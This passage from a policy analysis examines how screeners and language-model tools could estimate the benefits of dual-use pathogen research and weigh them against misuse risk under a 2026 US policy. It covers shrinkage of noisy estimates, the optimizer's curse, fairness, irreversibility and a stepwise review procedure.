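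According to a footnote to the definition of banned research, some of this research will help to develop vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures, and reviewers should weigh that benefit against the possible harm. The footnote could mean that a large enough benefit takes a project out of the banned category, in which case an estimate of the benefit could decide whether the project is legal to fund. It could also mean that the government has already done the weighing for that category, and that it matters only in borderline cases. A benefit estimate would then make no difference to a project that clearly meets the definition.

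Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding after a review. Before submitting the proposal, the applicant and a committee at the applicant's institution write an initial risk-benefit analysis. The committee has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, the applicant and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A new independent body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

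The people who make the benefit claim in this process want the grant, or work for the institution that would receive it. Committee members must have no conflict of interest with the research they review, but the applicant co-writes the assessment. The independent body will include experts in medical countermeasures and public health who could challenge an inflated claim, but its review is mainly meant to make sure the project doesn't fall under the ban. The policy defines 15 terms, including a long definition of "significant negative societal consequences" with examples from hospitals, trade and farming, but it does not define a benefit.

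The benefit may also change during the review, because the risk plan has to include any changes needed to keep the experiment outside the ban, and the changed experiment may answer a less useful question. The policy doesn't explicitly require anyone to estimate how much the changes would reduce the benefit, or to consider whether a different, safer method would work as well. A screener should estimate the value of the modified project, because that is the one the agency would fund.

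Agency heads can request a faster review if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. This is the only threshold the policy sets for benefits, and the policy doesn't explain how to tell whether a project meets it.

The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue detailed guidance, although another passage allows 180. Apparently none had done so by early December. In the meantime, potentially dangerous gain-of-function work identified at NIH remains paused (NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*). About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Scientists quoted there object that the risk may be modest, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that the possible benefit of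 the research is large because the disease burden is.

The same report says that scientists find the wording on risks and benefits too broad for them to tell in advance whether an experiment is allowed. Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warns that shutting down the research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. This warning is plausible, but neither it nor the government's case for the ban includes an estimate.

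Nor can US agencies adopt an agreed method from abroad, since the WHO reports that no international standard exists.

### What a screening tool would do with benefits

A language model that flags dual-use research could estimate each project's benefit, repeat the applicant's claims about it, or ignore it. The 2026 policy gives developers little reason to have the model estimate benefit. A tool that applied the policy's definitions would look for a biological agent, one of the seven outcomes and the possibility of serious harm. It could classify every proposal without considering what the research was for, unless the developer took the footnote on countermeasures into account.

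This is an inference from the rules, and it doesn't show that existing tools neglect benefits. A screener can test a tool with the altered proposals described earlier. The tool probably gives benefits no weight if removing them never changes its recommendation, and it relies on the applicant's claims if exaggerated promises do change it. A tool that only reports hazards can still be useful if someone estimates the benefit before anyone refuses the project. Tools that funders use to judge merit can leave out misuse risk. The "la Caixa" models, for example, were trained on ordinary review scores, which don't measure it.

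The 2026 policy neither requires nor forbids reviewers to use a language model. It requires agencies to report each year on the projects the independent body has reviewed and include any recommended changes to how reviewers assess risks and benefits. An agency that had tested a model's value estimates on its own past proposals could recommend in that report that reviewers use them.

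## Setting the estimate against misuse risk

A benefit estimate matters to a screener only in comparison with the harm the research could do. The simplest way to compare them is the net-benefit rule, which is to approve a project if

expected counterfactual benefit > added probability of misuse × harm if misuse happens

with both sides in DALYs. Only the added probability counts, for the same reason that only counterfactual benefit does. If a rival laboratory is about to publish the same method, refusing this project prevents hardly any misuse, just as approving it brings hardly any benefit.

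Suppose a study of how flu viruses resist drugs has an expected benefit of 2,000 DALYs, and misuse of its results could cause a pandemic with a loss of 100 million DALYs. If the study adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of that pandemic, its misuse risk is 1,000 DALYs, which is less than the benefit, so it passes; if it adds 1 in 10,000, the risk is 10,000 DALYs and it fails. The break-even point is 1 in 50,000, and nobody knows enough about unidentified attackers to tell whether the added probability is above or below that.

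Even the risk of accidents, which leave records, is uncertain by more than a factor of ten. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from Gryphon's estimate that accidents in US research on potentially pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year, a 50-fold range. It doubles these figures to include misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious, and multiplies them by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of such research worldwide. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year.

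Individual scientists disagree far more than this. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, the bioethicist Michael Selgelid cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby that a laboratory doing such work has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, allowing for the special precautions in his own laboratory, calculated a rate of one pandemic every 33 billion years. A full decision has to include the risk of accidents on the right-hand side of the rule.

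### How much risk a high score can offset

If the risk is this uncertain, a high benefit score would settle many cases only if it greatly raised the expected benefit. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how large that increase might be.

Suppose the benefits of proposals follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a lognormal distribution), with a median of 100 DALYs and a standard deviation equal to a factor of 10. About two-thirds of proposals are then worth between 10 and 1,000 DALYs. The average is 100 × exp(σ²/2), or about 1,417 DALYs, where σ is the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.303). The average is far above the median because the top 1% of proposals supply about half of the total benefit.

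A model estimates that one proposal is worth 10,000 DALYs. If the model's estimates have the same median and spread as the true benefits, this one is two standard deviations above the median. A perfect estimate would make the proposal worth about 7 times the average. But suppose the logarithms of the model's estimates have a correlation *r* of only 0.26 with the logarithms of the true benefits. For an estimate *z* standard deviations above the median,

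expected benefit ÷ average benefit = exp(*rz*σ − *r*²σ²/2)

With *z* = 2 this is exp(1.197 − 0.179), or about 2.8. The proposal's expected benefit is about 3,900 DALYs.

| Model's estimate (DALYs) | Expected benefit (DALYs) | Compared with the average proposal | Same comparison if the estimate were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 0.25 times | 0.0007 times |
| 100 | 1,180 | 0.8 times | 0.07 times |
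| 1,000 | 2,160 | 1.5 times | 0.7 times |
| 10,000 | 3,920 | 2.8 times | 7 times |
| 100,000 | 7,140 | 5 times | 71 times |

An estimate 100 times the median raises the expected benefit only 2.8-fold, for two reasons. A screener with no score should already assume the average benefit, which is 14 times the median. The correlation between estimate and benefit is also weak, so each tenfold increase in the model's estimate multiplies the expected benefit by 10^0.26, or 1.8.

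If misuse would cause a loss of 100 million DALYs, an average proposal could justify an added misuse probability of up to 1.4 in 100,000, and the high-scoring one could justify up to 3.9 in 100,000. The high score therefore changes the decision only if the expected loss from misuse is between about 1,400 and 3,900 DALYs. That range is narrow, given that the estimated probability of misuse could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

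The 0.26 comes from the UK grant study, where it was the correlation between Gemma's scores and human reviewers' average scores. No one knows how well any model's scores correlate with the true value of research. The same high score would raise the expected benefit 1.5-fold if that correlation were 0.1, and about 5-fold if it were 0.5. The averages also depend heavily on how common the very largest successes are, and the bell curve is only an assumption about that.

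### Choosing the highest estimates

People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upwards. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate.

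The effect grows with the number of options. If 100 proposals were each truly worth 100 DALYs and a model's errors had a standard deviation of a factor of 10, the highest estimate would typically be about 30,000 DALYs.

Screening can have this effect even if nobody tries to pick the highest estimate. A harmless project can pass with almost any benefit, but a hazardous one needs a high estimate. The hazardous projects that pass will therefore include many whose benefits the model overstated, and the overstatement will be largest for the most hazardous projects. In the table above, an estimate of 10,000 DALYs is 2.5 times the expected benefit, and an estimate of 100,000 is 14 times the expected benefit.

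Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction confirms that the expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Research projects differ enormously in value, which helps, but a model with a correlation of 0.26 has errors that are large even compared with those differences. The disappointment is most serious when a funder picks a few projects from hundreds, or when applicants can test many drafts on the model and submit the one that scores best.

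Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment they call "disciplined skepticism". For value estimates, this adjustment is the shrinkage described earlier. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that another paper reached a similar solution a year after Smith and Winkler.

### When benefit and hazard rise together

Shrinkage corrects the benefit side of the rule, but a high score may also be a reason to change the risk side. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. A powerful new laboratory method may be both valuable and dangerous because it lets people do something they could not do before.

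If high-scoring projects have 2.8 times the average benefit and also 2.8 times the average misuse risk, the score should not change the decision. A screener who raises the benefit estimate after a high score but takes the risk estimate from a standard table of pathogens would approve too many projects.

Errors in the two estimates can also be linked. Critics of the H5N1 experiments doubted their benefits partly because a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. Selgelid recounts Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall's reply that this is equally a reason to doubt the risks. If the ferret results don't apply to people, the benefits and risks are both smaller than estimated, and the decision may stay the same.

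The size of this effect depends on the correlation ρ between the two errors. If the logarithms of benefit and risk have standard errors of *s*_B and *s*_R, their ratio has a standard error of

√(*s*_B² + *s*_R² − 2ρ*s*_B*s*_R)

If the estimates of a proposal's benefit and misuse risk are each uncertain by a factor of 10, and their errors are independent, the ratio of benefit to risk is uncertain by a factor of 26. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces this to 10, and a correlation of −0.5 increases it to 54. Negative correlation is the dangerous case, and could arise if a judge who admires a project overrates its benefits and underrates its risks. Having different people or models estimate benefit and risk, without seeing each other's answers, should make this less likely.

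Linked errors matter most when a project's value comes from the power of its method, and much less when the value comes from the number of people who have the disease, because a large disease burden doesn't make a method easier to misuse.

### Who gains and who is exposed

The net-benefit rule adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. Suppose a project is expected to avert 2,000 DALYs, 1,900 of them in rich countries, and its misuse is expected to cause 1,000, 800 of them in poor countries. The project passes by a wide margin, but in poor countries it is expected to avert only 100 DALYs and cause 800.

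The bioethicist Alta Charo, whom Selgelid quotes, expects the benefits of gain-of-function research to go disproportionately to people who are better off or live in richer countries, because they have better access to healthcare. Timing makes this imbalance worse. Clancy estimates that basic research takes about 20 years to affect technology in rich countries, and that the gains take another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. An engineered pandemic could spread worldwide in weeks or months.

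The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On this view, the project above is unacceptable however large its total benefit. Selgelid finds this condition too strict because a small unfairness might be worth accepting for a very large gain. He prefers to treat fairness as a matter of degree.

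The people put at risk by research may not be the ones who benefit from it, and a single value score doesn't show this mismatch. The problem is less serious when the people at risk are also the main beneficiaries, or when a funder can change who benefits, for example by requiring that any resulting vaccine be sold cheaply in poorer countries.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Expected value is a sensible guide for bets that people can repeat, because gains and losses average out. It is less convincing when a single loss would be ruinous. Selgelid gives the example of a die roll that costs the player $100,000 on a six and pays $20,001 on any other number. The expected gain is 83 cents, but almost everyone would refuse to play, because many players could lose their house.

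A screener who assesses projects one at a time would miss how their small risks add up. If 1,000 approved projects each add 1 in 100,000 to the probability of a catastrophic pandemic, together they add about 1 in 100. A government might find that total unacceptable even if each project passes the net-benefit rule.

Irreversibility also gives a screener a reason to wait, because a funder can approve a delayed project later but can't recall a published method. Suppose that in the flu example there is a 90% chance that the misuse risk is 1,000 DALYs and a 10% chance that it is 10,000. The expected risk is 1,900 DALYs, so the project just passes with its benefit of 2,000. But suppose a year's study would show which figure is right, and a year's delay would reduce the benefit to 1,800. If the screener waits, there is a 90% chance that the project goes ahead with a net gain of 800 DALYs. Waiting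 is therefore worth 720 DALYs on average, compared with 100 for approving the project immediately.

This reasoning matters when a pandemic is possible, but much less for research whose misuse could cause only limited, local harm. Expected value is a reasonable guide for that research.

### Full weighing

People disagree about how much the benefits of research should count against its misuse risk. Supporters of full cost-benefit weighing argue that expressing costs and benefits in the same units shows what a decision depends on. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a quantitative analysis of gain-of-function research because qualitative arguments had failed to resolve the dispute over it.

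Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, carried out an unusually complete analysis of this kind for science as a whole. He compared a year of scientific research with a year's pause. The research improves health and incomes, but it also lets people engineer deadlier viruses a year sooner. In his simplest model, the benefits exceed the harms unless the new dangers raise the annual death rate by more than about 0.15 percentage points. He took forecasts from a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and subject experts debated such risks. The superforecasters' answers implied an increase of 0.0021 percentage points and the experts' implied 0.0385, so the benefits exceeded the harms on either forecast.

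The result changed when Clancy included the possibility of human extinction. The experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. On the experts' figures, a pause would be better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 95 to 470 years of the world's present welfare, depending on the health model. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, that future would have to be worth about 19,000 to 91,000 years.

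His analysis covers average research, so it can't justify any particular dangerous experiment. But it is a good argument for weighing benefits against risks, because it reduced a vague dispute about whether science is too dangerous to a disagreement about the probability of extinction and the value of the distant future.

Selgelid gives a hypothetical example of a single line of research. Without the research, H5N1 has a 10% chance of naturally causing a pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. The research has a 50% chance of leading to measures that would cut that toll to 40 million, but it also has a 1.1% chance of causing, through accident or misuse, a pandemic that could kill as many as 2.5 billion. With the research, expected deaths fall to 9.66 million, so it is justified under the net-benefit rule.

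The research prevents 3 million expected deaths but causes 2.66 million, so it would cause more deaths than it prevents if the pandemics it might start were just 13% more likely. Selgelid considers this method impractical for real policy, because nobody can list all the ways someone might misuse the research, let alone give each a probability.

### Fixed limits

Others would set limits that no benefit can override. The strictest version is the maximin rule, under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would rule out Selgelid's hypothetical research because the worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths with the research and 100 million without it. But the rule leaves out how unlikely the worst outcome is and how much good the research would do.

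The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes the more moderate rule of avoiding actions whose risk of catastrophe is above some minimum probability. The US Government's 2026 policy sets a limit of this general kind. Under the policy, some research should not happen "in any circumstance", and the ban expressly includes creating mirror organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. By the policy's definition, an experiment "has the potential" for a harmful outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, whatever its purpose. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research the first explicit one.

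The best argument for a fixed limit comes from the net-benefit rule. Suppose a type of experiment adds a 1% chance of a pandemic that would cause the loss of 100 million DALYs, so its misuse risk is 1 million DALYs. In the invented distribution above, only about one proposal in 30,000 has a benefit that large. A model with a correlation of 0.26 could never identify that proposal, because the expected benefit would reach 1 million DALYs only if the model's estimate were more than 11 standard deviations above the median. Banning the whole category would therefore sacrifice very little benefit, and reviewers would not have to argue with every applicant who promised a breakthrough.

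This argument works only for risks far above any likely benefit. Nearer the boundary, a fixed limit can reject good projects, and someone still has to decide where the boundary lies. Even some scientists who support tighter regulation complain that the US policy's wording is vague, according to SEJ.

A limit on catastrophic risk can also rule out both running an experiment and refusing it, if the experiment might cause a pandemic and refusing it might leave the world unprepared for one. The policy's footnote about weighing the benefits of medical countermeasures shows how hard it is to ignore benefits entirely.

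### A narrower use for benefit estimates

An intermediate position is that screeners should use benefit estimates to choose among acceptable projects and improve risky ones, but not to excuse a serious hazard. A model can be much less reliable in this role, because ranking two acceptable vaccine studies wrongly wastes some money, whereas approving the wrong pathogen experiment could kill people.

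Estimates can also prompt a search for safer designs. If a model estimates that most of a project's benefit would come from, say, better disease surveillance, a screener can look for safer ways to improve surveillance. This fits Evans's proposal to compare experiments by the ends they serve. Casadevall and Imperiale similarly think that risk-benefit analysis in general could at least help scientists design safer or more useful experiments, even though risks and benefits are hard to measure.

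Selgelid lists several ways to make such experiments safer, including using strains that cause only mild disease, that a vaccine already protects against, or that have been altered so they can't multiply outside a laboratory. These measures mainly prevent accidents and do less to prevent misuse, because someone could apply a published method to a more dangerous strain. To reduce misuse risk, a screener may need to change the research question or restrict which details researchers publish.

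*What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* puts the burden on researchers to show that gain-of-function experiments are the only way to get the information they need. That is a sensible default because researchers know the alternatives best, but they also have an interest in concluding that there are none.

The narrower view leaves out the hardest cases. When a screener has looked for a safer design and found none, someone still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk.

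### Whether a rough number is better than none

Supporters of weighing argue that screeners who would rather not estimate a project's benefit still imply a value for it when they decide. A screener who refuses a project with a misuse risk of 1,000 DALYs acts as if its benefit were worth less than that, while approval implies that it is worth more. Refusing a project can also cause harm. Sunstein points out that failing to develop genetically modified crops could be dangerous if those crops would have prevented famines.

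The reply is right that refusing a project has a downside, but it leaves out other reasons for refusing. Screeners may turn down a project because the law forbids it or because the people at risk never agreed to it, even if they don't think its benefit is small.

A false number can also do more harm than an openly stated judgement. In the invented example, the model's raw estimate was 10,000 DALYs, the expected benefit given that estimate was about 3,900, and the average for all proposals was about 1,400. A screener who ignores the model and uses the average will wrongly refuse the project if its misuse risk is between 1,400 and 3,900 DALYs. A screener who believes the raw estimate will wrongly approve it if the risk is between 3,900 and 10,000 DALYs. If risks are spread evenly between 1,400 and 10,000 DALYs, believing the raw estimate loses about six times as many DALYs as ignoring the model.

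The corrected figure of 3,900 would be better than either, but only if the correlation of 0.26 is about right. An open judgement has the advantage that other people can recognise it as a judgement and argue with it. A precise number may discourage them from arguing, especially if they don't know how it was calculated. Selgelid concludes that there is probably no exact formula for these decisions, and that the decisions should reflect the public's values and attitude to risk. A corrected estimate with a wide range is compatible with that view if the screener treats it as one piece of evidence.

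### A procedure for screeners

A screener should estimate a proposal's risk before seeing its benefit, because a promising benefit can influence how people see the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses fears about a particle collider, accepts that benefits can be weighed against a small risk of catastrophe, but points out that they can never make the risk negligible.

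Some requirements should also apply regardless of how a project's benefits and risks compare. Under the 2017 US guidance, a project also needed sound science and a team able to work safely and respond quickly to an accident, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. A large benefit could not make up for unsafe work. In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) draw on their experience of federal review boards to recommend a layered review of the possible consequences for society.

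The procedure below combines these ideas with the limits of current models.

| Step | What the model's value estimate may change | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Apply legal bans and other fixed limits | Nothing | Whether a banned project can proceed |
| 2. Estimate the risks of misuse and accidents | A high score for novelty may prompt a second look at the hazard | The risk estimate may not fall because the benefit is large |
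| 3. Look for a safer design | How much benefit each design is expected to keep | The screener may not conclude from it that no safer design exists |
| 4. Estimate the counterfactual benefit | How far the project is above or below the average for similar ones, after shrinkage | Outside figures for disease burden and the chance of a pandemic |
| 5. Compare the ranges for benefit and risk | Whether a borderline project goes to an expert panel | It may not approve a hazardous project without the panel |
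| 6. Check who is exposed, and add up the risk from all approved projects | Nothing, unless it shows separately who would benefit | The limit on total risk |
| 7. Rank the acceptable projects for funding | Their order | It may not bring back a project that failed an earlier step |

Suppose a project to create drug-resistant flu viruses is legal to fund and has a misuse risk of 1,000 to 10,000 DALYs. Similar projects have an average benefit of 1,417 DALYs, and the model's high score raises the estimate for this one to about 3,900. Both figures fall within the risk range, so the score doesn't show whether the benefit exceeds the risk, and the project would have to go to a panel.

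At step 3, however, the screener finds that the team could study resistant viruses already present in patients instead of making new ones. This would keep 80% of the benefit and cut the misuse risk tenfold, to between 100 and 1,000 DALYs. Even without the high score, the new design has an expected benefit of about 1,130 DALYs, more than the highest estimate of its risk. The redesign improves the ratio of benefit to risk eightfold, compared with 2.8-fold for the score. If the project also passes step 6, the score affects only its place in the funding queue.
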